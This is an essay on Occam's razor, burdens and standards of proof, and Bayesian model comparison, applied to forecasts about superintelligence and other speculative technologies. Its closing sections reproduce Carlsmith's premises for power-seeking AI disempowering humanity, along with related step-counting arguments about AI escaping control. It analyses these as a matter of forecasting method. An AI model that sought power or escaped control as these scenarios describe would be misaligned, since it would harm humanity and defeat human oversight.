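# Occam's razor and the burden of proof in debates about speculative technological futures

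## What Occam's razor and the burden of proof are

Occam's razor, or the principle of parsimony, is the rule of preferring the simpler hypothesis, other things being equal. The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence for one side of a dispute. If nobody supplies any, the other side's view stands. People appeal to both when they argue about technologies that do not yet exist, or exist only in an early form, and that might change the world a great deal. Examples include superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks; molecular manufacturing, which would use molecule-sized machines to build goods with atomic precision; and medicine that would lengthen human life by many decades.

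In a typical exchange about AI, both people claim to hold the simpler view and place the burden of proof on the other. The sceptic expects AI to become useful, as many technologies have, and then level off. The sceptic calls this the simple view because it requires no unprecedented event, and thinks that anyone who predicts superintelligence must prove it. The other person replies that AI has been improving for years and that the simplest assumption is that it will continue to improve. On this view, the sceptic is assuming a barrier that nobody has found, and should have to show that it exists.

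### The razor

Occam's razor is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English Franciscan philosopher. Its best-known wording, that entities are not to be multiplied beyond necessity, appears nowhere in his texts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*. It comes from John Punch, an Irish Franciscan who wrote in 1639. *Ockham's Razor*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober (2026), quotes Ockham's own phrase as "plurality should not be posited without necessity". The idea was older than Ockham. Many medieval philosophers had taken it from Aristotle, and Newton later made a version of it his first rule of reasoning.

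Ockham was more cautious with the principle than most people who now cite it. He never used it to deny that something exists, only to avoid positing it without good reason. Sober calls this a "razor of silence" and contrasts it with a "razor of denial". When A alone explains an event, someone using the razor of silence doesn't assert B but leaves open whether it is true, while someone using the razor of denial concludes that B is false.

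Forecasters often treat a reason to leave something out of an explanation as a reason to deny that it exists. If a technology's past progress can be explained without a ceiling, a historian of that progress can leave ceilings out, but there may still be one. Similarly, explaining the present world without superintelligence does not show that the future will lack it. Both people in the exchange about AI want to deny something, so they need a further argument. They also cannot leave the question open, because a prediction for 2050 has to put the ceiling somewhere, or at least spread probability over the places where it might be.

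"Simpler" has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes the number of kinds of thing in a theory, the number of individual things, and the number and conciseness of its basic principles. Materialism about the mind has fewer kinds of thing than dualism, which holds that the mental and the physical are both fundamental. The entry uses the neutrino to illustrate the number of individual things. In the 1930s physicists found that when radioactive atoms emitted electrons, half a unit of spin (a property that particles carry in fixed amounts) went missing. They posited one new particle with a spin of one half. Ten particles with a spin of one twentieth each would have accounted for the missing spin just as well, and would also have added only one new kind of thing. But physicists had an explanatory reason to prefer one particle. No experiment had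 ever found a twentieth of a unit missing, so a theory with ten particles would have needed an extra law to explain why they always came in tens.

The preference for fewer things can conflict with the preference for simpler laws. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers posited an unseen planet, Neptune. This added an object to the solar system but kept the laws of motion as simple as before.

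Much of the confusion about technology comes from this trade-off between assuming fewer kinds of thing and assuming fewer laws. The sceptic about AI is right that a future without superintelligence contains one fewer kind of thing. The other person is also right that a single rule for past and future is shorter than one rule for the past, another for later, and a date when the second takes over.

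Sober describes a similar dispute that animal psychologists have had for years. In one set of experiments, people took food away if they saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it, and the chimpanzees learned to reach where the experimenters could not see them. Some psychologists infer that chimpanzees form beliefs about what others see. Sceptics answer that chimpanzees need only track behaviour, which everyone agrees they can do, so there is no reason to posit a further ability. Defenders of mind reading reply that the sceptics need a new explanation for each experiment, whereas one ability explains them all. Both are genuine parsimony arguments, and the dispute continues.

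Two further restrictions on the razor matter for forecasts. It applies only when other things are equal, and the biologist Kent Holsinger, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that rival hypotheses seldom explain the facts equally well. It can also be a rule about what to believe or only about what to assume for practical purposes. An engineer may assume that a trend will continue when planning next year's budget, without having a view on whether it will continue until 2050.

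### The burden of proof in court

According to the same entry, philosophers who use the razor against a rival theory seem to be trying less to refute it than to shift the burden of proof. The two moves in the exchange about AI are therefore often the same move. The meaning of a burden of proof is clearest in law, where judges have had to work out the details.

In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the parents of a boy with learning disabilities challenged the education plan that a Maryland school district had drawn up for him. The administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden of proof on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the district bore the burden, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The US Supreme Court sided with the district, applying the ordinary rule that the party who asks for relief must make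 the case. One reason for that rule, which the Court quoted from a treatise on evidence, is that a plaintiff generally wants to change the present state of affairs. The Court also said that very few cases are so evenly balanced that the burden settles them.

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to refer to two burdens. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is closely balanced. The party with the burden of production must present evidence at a given point in the proceedings. Michigan Courts' *Burdens of Proof/Persuasion and Production*, a guide to court practice, explains that the burden of production may shift several times during a trial, while the burden of persuasion generally stays with the plaintiff. People debating technology tend to miss this distinction. A forecaster who presents evidence of twenty years of steady improvement may fairly ask the sceptic for evidence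 in return, but this does not shift the burden of persuasion to the sceptic.

The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden of proof, is how strong the evidence must be. In most civil cases the standard is the balance of probabilities, which means the judge must think the claim more likely true than false. For a criminal conviction, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The US Supreme Court defended this higher standard in *In re Winship* (1970) as a way to reduce the risk of convicting people by mistake. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court said that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the two sides and indicates how much the decision matters. Raising the standard protects the side resisting a claim from mistakes, but increases the risk that a true claim will be rejected.

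For some years, English judges confused serious claims with improbable ones. Lord Hoffmann corrected them in a child-protection case, *In re B (Children)* (2008). He explained that an improbable event may take better evidence to prove, but the standard of proof stays the same, and a serious event need not be improbable. If one of two people certainly assaulted a child, it would be absurd to start by reasoning that assault is serious and so neither is likely to have done it. The same caution applies to forecasts of enormous change. The size of the change affects what is at stake, but people have to argue separately about whether it is improbable.

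The analogy with courts fails in one respect, because a court must give judgment, while a forecaster can answer with a probability such as 30 percent. Courts therefore need a rule for settling doubt. Hoffmann described the law as a binary system in which a disputed fact gets the value 1 or 0, and the burden of proof resolves any remaining doubt.

### Possible, attainable, likely enough to act on

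People who demand proof about a future technology often do not say what they want proved. They could mean at least three things: that the technology is physically possible, that someone could develop it by a certain date, or that it is likely enough to act on.

Whether something is physically possible depends on the laws of nature, so an argument from known physics or chemistry can sometimes settle the question without evidence about budgets or rates of progress. Some people then treat the remaining questions as a formality because they assume that whatever can happen will. Philosophers call this a principle of plenitude, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with Occam's razor. In 1931 the physicist Paul Dirac showed that quantum mechanics permits magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole. Although nobody had observed one, he argued that it would be surprising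 if none existed. Many physicists agreed, though critics compared the reasoning to eighteenth-century arguments for mermaids. In its modest form, the principle implies only that a possible thing will occur given enough time and space, so it doesn't support a forecast that something will happen by a particular date.

A forecaster needs evidence about how fast the work is going, what obstacles remain and how much effort people will put in to show that a technology is attainable by 2050. A chemist could establish that molecular manufacturing breaks no physical law without knowing whether it will take twenty years or a thousand. A critic who finds a timetable unconvincing and concludes that the technology is impossible also confuses possibility with timing.

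How likely a technology must be before people should act on it depends partly on what happens if they wait. Judges have faced this problem in family law. The UK Supreme Court's *Re S-B (Children)* (2009) concerned two brothers. The older had bruises at four weeks old, probably caused by one of his parents. The younger, born a year later, had never been harmed, but social workers had taken him from his mother for fear that he would be. The judges restated the English rule that a past event must be more likely than not before a court may treat it as a fact, while future harm need only be "a possibility that cannot sensibly be ignored", given how grave it would be. A court may therefore act on a smaller chance that a child will die than that a child will miss school.

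The rule also requires a prediction of harm to rest on proved facts. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of S-B (Children)* (2009) records that the trial judge was wrong to find a risk to William on the basis of a real possibility that his mother had injured Jason. By the same reasoning, a forecaster's growth figures have to be right, but the event in the forecast may call for preparation even if it is less likely than not. Family judges have no authority over forecasting, but their rule shows that "prove it will happen" is too strong a demand when the question is whether to take precautions.

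### Near and far limits

Two hypotheses about a technology's ceiling recur in these debates. The near-limit hypothesis is that the technology will level off before it transforms society. The far-limit hypothesis is that any ceiling lies well beyond the point of transformation. AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more, is usually called transformative AI.

The far-limit hypothesis is that the limits are too far off to matter for the question at hand. People who say "no limits" usually mean this, though opponents sometimes describe the hypothesis as the belief that there are no limits at all. Almost nobody believes that, since any computer needs energy and gives off heat, and no signal inside it travels faster than light. Pointing out that everything has limits therefore doesn't answer the hypothesis, because its supporters agree and the dispute is over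 where the limit lies. The fact that nobody has found a limit doesn't show that it is far away either, at least until someone explains why a nearby one would have been found by now.

The two hypotheses do not cover every case, since a ceiling could lie just past the point of transformation. A distant ceiling is also weak evidence about dates, because people may approach it slowly, run out of money or decide to stop. A government that banned a technology would halt its progress without revealing anything about how far it could have gone.

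### Reasoning with little direct evidence

Direct evidence for either hypothesis is scarce. The event has not happened, it has no close precedent whose frequency one could look up, and nobody can test it in advance. If a company gave 60-year-old volunteers a treatment that it said would let people live to 150, the direct result would take ninety years. Researchers could measure signs of ageing in the meantime, but they would then have to argue about what those signs imply for people of 150. Similarly, the only direct proof that an AI system can exceed some level of ability is a system that has already done so.

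What remains is indirect evidence, and probability theory offers a way to weigh it. A prior probability is the probability that a person gives a hypothesis before counting the evidence in question. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable that evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, connects them:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

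Suppose a forecaster ignores intermediate cases and gives the far-limit hypothesis a probability of 20 percent and the near-limit hypothesis 80 percent, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The technology then improves at its old pace for five more years. The forecaster thinks this is 90 percent likely if the limit is far off and 30 percent likely if it is near, because a near limit would probably have begun to slow progress. The Bayes factor is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the probability of a far limit rises to about 43 percent. A colleague who started at 80 percent, with odds of 4 to 1, and reads the evidence the same way ends at 12 to 1, or about 92 percent.

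So the two can agree on every fact, and on what the facts imply, and still assign very different probabilities. The gap closes more slowly when the evidence is weak. If the forecaster had thought the five good years 85 percent likely even under a near ceiling, perhaps because ceilings tend to become visible only late, the Bayes factor would have been about 1.06 and the 20 percent would have risen to 21. When most of the available evidence is this weak, the final probability depends almost entirely on the starting one. A person who calls one of these hypotheses the simple one is in effect asking for it to start with a higher probability, and needs to give a reason for that.

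## How simplicity can make a hypothesis more probable

Simplicity can make a hypothesis more probable under Bayes' rule in two ways. The simpler hypothesis can have a higher prior probability, or the evidence can favour it through the Bayes factor. Statisticians understand the second way better, and it works even when both hypotheses have the same prior probability.

### The Occam factor

In *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, the physicist David MacKay (2003) asks what comes next in the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people answer 15 and 19, because the rule seems to be "add 4". But a cubic formula also produces these four numbers, and continues with −19.9 and 1043.8. Both rules fit perfectly, so fit cannot explain why the first is better.

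The cubic rule could have produced many more sequences than the adding rule. MacKay lets the adding rule's first number and step be any whole number from −50 to 50. That allows about 10,000 combinations, so the rule gives the observed sequence a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The cubic rule has a first number and three fractions to set, and gives the same sequence a probability of about 2.5 in a trillion. The Bayes factor is therefore about 40 million in favour of the adding rule. The probabilities of all the possible data under any hypothesis must add up to 1, and under a more flexible hypothesis that total is spread over more possibilities.

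The same reasoning works for models with continuous parameters, which are quantities that the analyst adjusts to fit the data. Let H be a model with one parameter w, and D the data. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the values that w might have, with each value weighted by its prior probability:

P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | w, H) × P(w | H) dw

The averaging is what produces the penalty. If analysts compared models only by their best-fitting values, adding a parameter could never make a model look worse, since they could always set the new parameter to zero. When the data pick out a narrow range of values for w, a simple approximation holds:

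P(D | H) ≈ best fit × (posterior width of w ÷ prior width of w)

Here the best fit is the probability of the data at the best value of w. The prior width is the range of values the model allowed before the data came in, and the posterior width is the range that remains plausible afterwards. MacKay calls the ratio of the posterior width to the prior width the Occam factor.

Suppose an analyst has twenty years of figures on a technology's performance. In the simpler model, performance improves at a constant percentage rate, while in the richer model, the rate changed after ten years by some amount between −50 and +50 percentage points. The data narrow that change to a range one point wide, so the Occam factor is 1/100. To break even, the best version of the richer model must make the data a hundred times more probable than the simpler model does. If it makes them only five times more probable,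 the Bayes factor is 20 to 1 for the simpler model. If it makes them a thousand times more probable, the Bayes factor is 10 to 1 for the richer one. With ordinary bell-shaped errors, a hundredfold improvement requires a measured change about three standard errors away from zero. A real change of any size would soon meet that requirement, so the penalty is modest.

The penalty also depends on what the analyst thought possible beforehand. If the richer model had allowed changes of only −5 to +5 points, the data would have narrowed the range to a tenth of its width, and the model would have needed to fit only ten times better. The astronomy paper *Inferring the Spatial and Energy Distribution of Gamma Ray Burst Sources. II* warns that the marginal likelihood is much more sensitive to the width of the prior than parameter estimates are.

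A hypothesis is not penalised for a parameter that the data do not narrow at all. MacKay illustrates this with a picture of a tree that has part of a box showing on either side of the trunk. There could be one box behind the tree or two. If there are two, their heights and colours match by coincidence, to which he gives chances of 1 in 20 and 1 in 16. The tree or the nearer box must also hide an edge of each box, with a chance of about 1 in 2 for each edge. Multiplying these chances gives odds of roughly 1000 to 1 in favour of a single box. The two-box hypothesis also has a parameter for whether the left or the right box is nearer to the viewer. But the picture gives no information about that, so the parameter's Occam factor is 1 and it does not change the odds.

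The tree matters for arguments about ceilings. A model in which a technology has a ceiling somewhere above its present level has an extra parameter, the height of the ceiling. People often assume that Occam's razor counts against the model for this reason. It does so only to the extent that the data narrow the height down. If the past figures would have looked the same wherever the ceiling lay, the model with a ceiling fits as well as the model without one and loses nothing for its extra parameter. (Whether past figures would look the same is a separate question, about fitting growth curves.)

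Dunstan, Crowne and Drew (2020), in *Easy computation of the Bayes Factor to fully quantify Occam's razor*, also point out that a model which fit the data but could have failed to is preferable to one that was bound to fit. Fast technological progress therefore gives little support to a forecaster's theory that would also have fit slow progress or none.

### AIC and BIC

Calculating a marginal likelihood can be laborious, so statisticians often use shortcuts. The two best known are the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC). Both need only the number of parameters k, the number of data points n, and L, the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, multiplied through by n, they are:

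AIC score = ln L − k

BIC score = ln L − (k/2) × ln n

The analyst picks the model with the higher score. (Most software multiplies both scores by −2 and picks the lower.) Under AIC, a model with one extra parameter must fit about 2.7 times better to break even, regardless of sample size. Under BIC, it must fit √n times better, which is 10 times for 100 data points and 100 times for 10,000. The square root comes from the Occam factor, because the range of plausible values for a parameter is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, as *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) shows for a simple case. BIC's penalty therefore approximates the Occam factor but ignores the width of the prior range.

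With 100 data points and an extra parameter that improves the fit fivefold, AIC favours the richer model and BIC the simpler one. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober see no conflict here, because BIC is meant to identify the model that is most probably true and AIC the one that will predict best. A model that fits its data too closely also fits the accidental errors in them, which will not recur. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved in 1973 that his formula corrects for this and gives an unbiased estimate of predictive accuracy. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), Forster and Sober argued that Akaike's result lets the data support a choice of curve, which earlier philosophers had thought only prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory could decide. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, by contrast, thought the weight given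 to simplicity was a matter of taste.

Neither formula helps much with a forecast for 2050. Akaike's result applies to new data from the same process that produced the old data, such as a repeat of last year's measurements. A long-range forecaster needs to know whether that process will stay the same, and neither formula has a term for how far ahead the forecast is.

Counting parameters is also a crude way to measure a model's flexibility. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, point to the success of very complex models in protein folding and climate forecasting, and to the surprising benefits of models with more parameters than data points. They treat parsimony as a stand-in for scientific goals such as accurate predictions and understandable models, and conclude that scientists sometimes need the more complex model. This is compatible with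 MacKay's account, in which a model's complexity depends on how widely it spreads its predictions as well as on its number of parameters.

### The length of a description

Another way to measure simplicity is by the length of a message. Someone can send a colleague a set of data by describing a model, giving the values of its parameters, and listing the errors that remain. A richer model takes more space for the parameters and less for the errors. According to the principle of minimum description length, the best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

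Measuring simplicity by message length is largely equivalent to measuring it by probability, because a message of b bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−b). Each extra bit halves the probability. Reporting a parameter that the data have narrowed to a hundredth of its range takes about 6.6 bits, because 2^6.6 is roughly 100. MacKay notes that the best length for the parameter part of the message is almost exactly the logarithm of the Occam factor.

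By contrast, the length of the first part of the message, which describes the model, acts as a prior probability. Anyone who uses it therefore takes the first of the two routes, favouring short laws before seeing any data. The statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed something similar in 1921, suggesting that simpler equations should have higher prior probabilities. The philosopher Karl Popper objected that this can break the rules of probability. Every straight line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the curve is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the curve is a parabola". The usual reply is to compare straight lines with parabolas whose squared term is not zero, so that neither group includes the other. The near-limit and far-limit hypotheses already exclude each other, so Popper's objection does not apply to preferring one of them as simpler.

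The mathematician Ray Solomonoff took the idea furthest in 1964. He proposed a prior for any sequence of 0s and 1s, and his followers hope to translate every prediction problem into that form. For a sequence x:

prior weight of x = sum of 2^(−length of p), over the programs p whose output begins with x

The sum that defines Solomonoff's prior counts only programs with no unnecessary instructions at the end. A sequence gets more weight if a short program can print it, and also if many programs can. A long row of zeros gets a lot of weight because a two-line program that prints 0 for ever produces it. "Ten zeros and then ones for ever" needs a longer program with a counter, so it gets less weight. The prior therefore seems to justify the natural prediction that the zeros will continue.

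However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the second program would be shorter in a "gruesome" language, whose basic operations include switching from zeros to ones. The name comes from "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is grue if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has and it is blue. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, and a person who grew up with the word "grue" would find "green" more complicated.

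The standard reply is a result called the invariance theorem. A programmer can write a translator from any general-purpose language into any other, so changing the language never lengthens a description by more than the length of the translator. A hypothesis that is shorter by a large enough margin therefore stays shorter, but a small difference can reverse. Suppose the translators between two languages take 200 bits each way. If hypothesis A is 10,000 bits shorter than hypothesis B in one language, it will be shorter in the other too. But if A takes 100 bits and B takes 105, A gets 2^5, or 32, times the weight. In the other language A might take 108 bits and B 102, and then B gets 64 times the weight. The theorem allows this. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that nobody has to pick a language with a short translator, so the complexity of any one sequence can differ between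 two languages by any amount.

How simple a forecast seems can also depend on the forecaster's usual tools. An engineer who usually works with exponential curves can describe continued growth briefly, but needs an extra clause to say that it levels off. An ecologist who studies populations starts with curves that flatten, and so needs the extra clause for growth that continues. Each would honestly describe the other's forecast as more complicated.

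Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter reply in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that the choice of language is a problem only for short sequences. With enough data, predictions no longer depend on the language, and a forecaster can lengthen the sequence by putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of it. Neth answers that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, and that computable approximations do not always converge on the same predictions. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity is the reason the method works. Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns any pattern that a computer could generate because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, and weights unrelated to length would also achieve this.

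The suggestion about scientific knowledge is the most useful part of the reply for technology forecasters, whose own data may be a few dozen yearly figures. But once they include everything known about physics, engineering and economics, most of the answer will come from those facts.

### Sober's objection to a general razor

Sober thinks parsimony generally works this way. When it is a good guide, facts about the subject make it so, and these may be quite different in different fields. The philosopher Joel Velasco, reviewing Sober's book on the razor, summarises Sober's view that parsimony is not a value in its own right, and that a parsimonious theory is therefore preferable only where parsimony accompanies something else of value, such as a higher probability of the evidence.

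Biologists infer that the common ancestor of today's birds had wings, because the alternative is that wings evolved separately many times. Sober, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, treats this as a parsimony argument and holds that arguments for common causes usually depend on empirical assumptions. The argument about wings works only if wings are hard to evolve. Counting separate origins would be much weaker evidence for a trait that appears and disappears easily, such as colour.

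The history of biogeography shows how counting a theory's assumptions can fail without such facts. Darwin explained why different regions have different species by two processes, migration and natural selection. His rivals added vanished land bridges and, later, moving continents, and critics complained that they were adding whatever each new case required. Geologists established in the 1960s that continents do move, while the great land bridges across the oceans turned out not to have existed. Both ideas added an assumption to Darwin's explanation, so scientists could not tell which was right by counting assumptions and needed evidence from the sea floor.

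In defence of a general razor, the philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that simplicity is evidence for truth, and that this is a basic principle of reason which needs no support from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a defence is hard to tell from no defence. Bayesians argue more convincingly that the Occam factor operates in every subject because it follows from the rules of probability. But MacKay agrees that the factor's size depends on the prior ranges of the parameters, and says that no inference is possible without assumptions. Sober can accept the mathematics and point out that those ranges come from knowledge of the subject.

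In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) gives a qualified defence of the razor based on machine learning theory. The defence applies to whole classes of hypotheses. A class's complexity is the largest number of cases for which it contains a hypothesis to match every possible set of yes-or-no answers. If a class can match any answers to 50 cases, we learn nothing from finding that it matches the actual ones. The simpler the class, the fewer data a learner needs before the hypothesis that fits them best is probably close to the best in the class. This is a general reason to choose from a simpler class. However, the guarantee compares a hypothesis only with others in the same class. If they are all bad, the learner will choose a bad one, and only prior knowledge can help with that. The theory also assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones,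 which is what people dispute when they argue about a technology's limits.

The two sides are closer than they appear, because a general mechanism penalises flexibility and local facts determine how large the penalty is. Someone who calls a forecast simpler without giving such facts has not yet given a reason to think it more probable.

### Simple laws and extravagant worlds

A theory with very simple laws can predict a world that contains an enormous number of things. A two-line program can print zeros forever, and a few equations of physics describe billions of galaxies. Leibniz thought this combination was a mark of perfection, and Sober's *Parsimony* quotes his description of our world as "at the same time the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena."

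Debates about speculative technology often depend on whether simplicity is measured by a hypothesis's laws or by the world it describes. The far-limit hypothesis has the simpler law because it adds no barrier, while the near-limit hypothesis may need a barrier but describes a simpler world.

The formal results favour simple laws. AIC and BIC count the parameters in a model, Solomonoff's prior depends on the length of a program, and the Occam factor measures how widely a model spread its predictions before the data were observed. None of these has a term for how strange the predicted future is or how many new kinds of thing it contains. A sceptic who says that superintelligence is improbable because it would be so remarkable may be right, but needs evidence that remarkable things of this sort are rare, which the formal results do not provide.

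Some philosophers also want to count the things in the world, but they disagree about which ones. Jonathan Schaffer proposes that the razor should apply only to fundamental things, so that whatever is made out of them does not count against a theory. By that standard, including a superintelligence made of ordinary computer chips would not make a forecast any less simple, however much the superintelligence changed the world. Sam Baron and Jonathan Tallant reply that scientists do not choose theories this way.

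But simple laws give the far-limit hypothesis only a small advantage. Suppose the clause "and it levels off before transforming society" adds 3 bits to a description, which would favour the far-limit hypothesis by 8 to 1. Specifying the year in which progress stops would add another 5 bits if there were 32 possible years, but the near-limit hypothesis covers all 32. Each version gets a thirty-second of the hypothesis's weight, so together they weigh as much as the hypothesis with no year specified. The total penalty is therefore 3 bits, and a change of language can easily reverse a difference of that size, as it did for the engineer and the ecologist.

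Adding a barrier to a forecast may not make the forecast less simple. If known physics or economics already implies the barrier, it follows from laws that both sides accept and adds no new assumption. The far-limit hypothesis usually includes a ceiling too, though a higher one. In that case the forecasts differ only in the height of the ceiling, and a high ceiling is not simpler than a low one.

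## Counting the steps each forecast needs

Most people who use Occam's razor against a forecast don't measure the length of its laws or count its adjustable parameters. They count the events that would have to happen for it to come true, and object that the story needs too many things to go right (or wrong, if the forecast is of a disaster). This objection has a firmer basis than most appeals to simplicity, because it follows from a theorem of probability called the conjunction rule:

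P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. The second factor is at most 1, so A and B together are never more probable than A alone. A forecast that needs many steps can therefore be improbable even if each step is likely. If it needs ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole forecast has about a 35 percent chance.

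Adding detail to a claim cannot make it more probable, but this rule does not rank rival forecasts. "AI will level off because chips stop improving" cannot be more probable than "AI will level off". It may still be more probable than "AI will transform society", even though that forecast has fewer clauses.

### Why detailed stories persuade

People break the conjunction rule easily. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 students a sketch of a woman named Linda, who was outspoken and had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Perhaps some of them took "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. But when the psychologists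 changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, though 36 percent made the same mistake on a version of the problem.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The estimates averaged 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. Because different people made the two estimates, no individual forecaster contradicted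 himself, but the two averages cannot both be right. The psychologists attribute the result to the invasion being a plausible cause of the suspension. People find it natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred, and that higher probability raises their estimate of both happening.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that many such errors disappear when the questions are about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. That remedy is hard to apply to superintelligence because there is no large set of similar cases to count. Vivid accounts of AI escaping control or of the AI boom collapsing are therefore likely to seem more probable than they are.

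### Carlsmith's six premises

One way to avoid being persuaded by a forecast just because it makes a good story is to write out its steps and give each a probability. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for the worry that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true.

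| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
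| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the figure of about 5 percent unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. Modest increases in the probabilities of the premises are enough to produce such a change. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five takes the product from 5 to 12 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. A reader who is now certain of the first two premises and leaves the other four unchanged gets 10 percent.

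The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), had already given each step a range of probabilities. His argument had three steps: people build computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years, those computers rapidly make themselves far more intelligent, and the world changes beyond recognition. Nielsen thought a reasonable person could give each of the first two steps anything from 10 to 90 percent, and the third 20 to 90 percent. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.2 percent, and multiplying the highest gives 73 percent. He considered both ends extreme and suggested about 1 to 50 percent for someone with moderate views.

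Nielsen excluded very low figures on the grounds that nobody understood the brain or intelligence well enough to justify them. He concluded that even 1 in 500 was too high for people to dismiss the idea as outlandish. The exercise supports that modest conclusion, but a range from 1 to 50 percent settles little else. The exercise also depends on treating ignorance as a reason for middling probabilities, and the danger of this becomes clear when someone adds a step.

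### How the number of steps changes the answer

A commenter on Nielsen's essay proposed adding a step between the second and third, in which the intelligent machines would have to care about the physical world instead of retreating into virtual ones. Nielsen replied that this doesn't change the overall probability, because the probabilities of the two smaller steps must multiply to the probability of the step they replace. The commenter answered that someone following Nielsen's method would give each smaller step its own range of 20 to 90 percent, making the combined range 4 to 81 percent. Although Nielsen was right about the mathematics, people would use his method the way the commenter described.

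The same argument can be divided into very different numbers of steps. At a forecasting conference in 2026, the producer of Liron Shapira's AI debate programme presented the case for catastrophe as a train with eleven stops, each an objection at which a sceptic could get off. *Where Do YOU Get Off the Doom Train?* (Shapira, 2026) also links to a version with 83 stops. Suppose a listener gives each objection a 5 percent chance of being sound. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 57 percent chance that none of the eleven objections is sound, but only a 1.4 percent chance for the 83. Many stops in the longer list are variants of one objection, such as cutting off the AI's electricity and turning off the internet, so a listener who has rejected one should be more willing to reject the others.

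In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the writer Richard Hanania counts objections the same way and reaches the sceptical conclusion. If there are ten arguments against catastrophe and each has a 20 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 89 percent. Hanania then lists eight actual arguments, with probabilities he says he made up, which leave a 12 percent chance that the pessimists are right. He concedes that some of the arguments overlap. One pair is that intelligence is less powerful than people suppose and that it is less unified. Another is that AI will be easy to align with human wishes and that it won't seek power unless someone programs it to. If the less probable argument in each pair is entirely contained in the other, the pessimists' chance rises to 22 percent.

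The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is the journalist Nate Silver's 2015 list of six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each about a 50 percent chance, which made the nomination less than 2 percent likely. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74 percent. Silver should have given the later stages higher probabilities, because a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

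Multiplying the probabilities of a forecast's steps can greatly understate its chance of coming true if the steps depend on the same unknown. Suppose three steps all depend on how hard advanced AI is to control. If control is hard, each step independently has a 90 percent chance, and if control is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. A forecaster who thinks the two cases equally likely will give every step 50 percent, and may multiply these to get 12.5 percent. The right answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5 percent.

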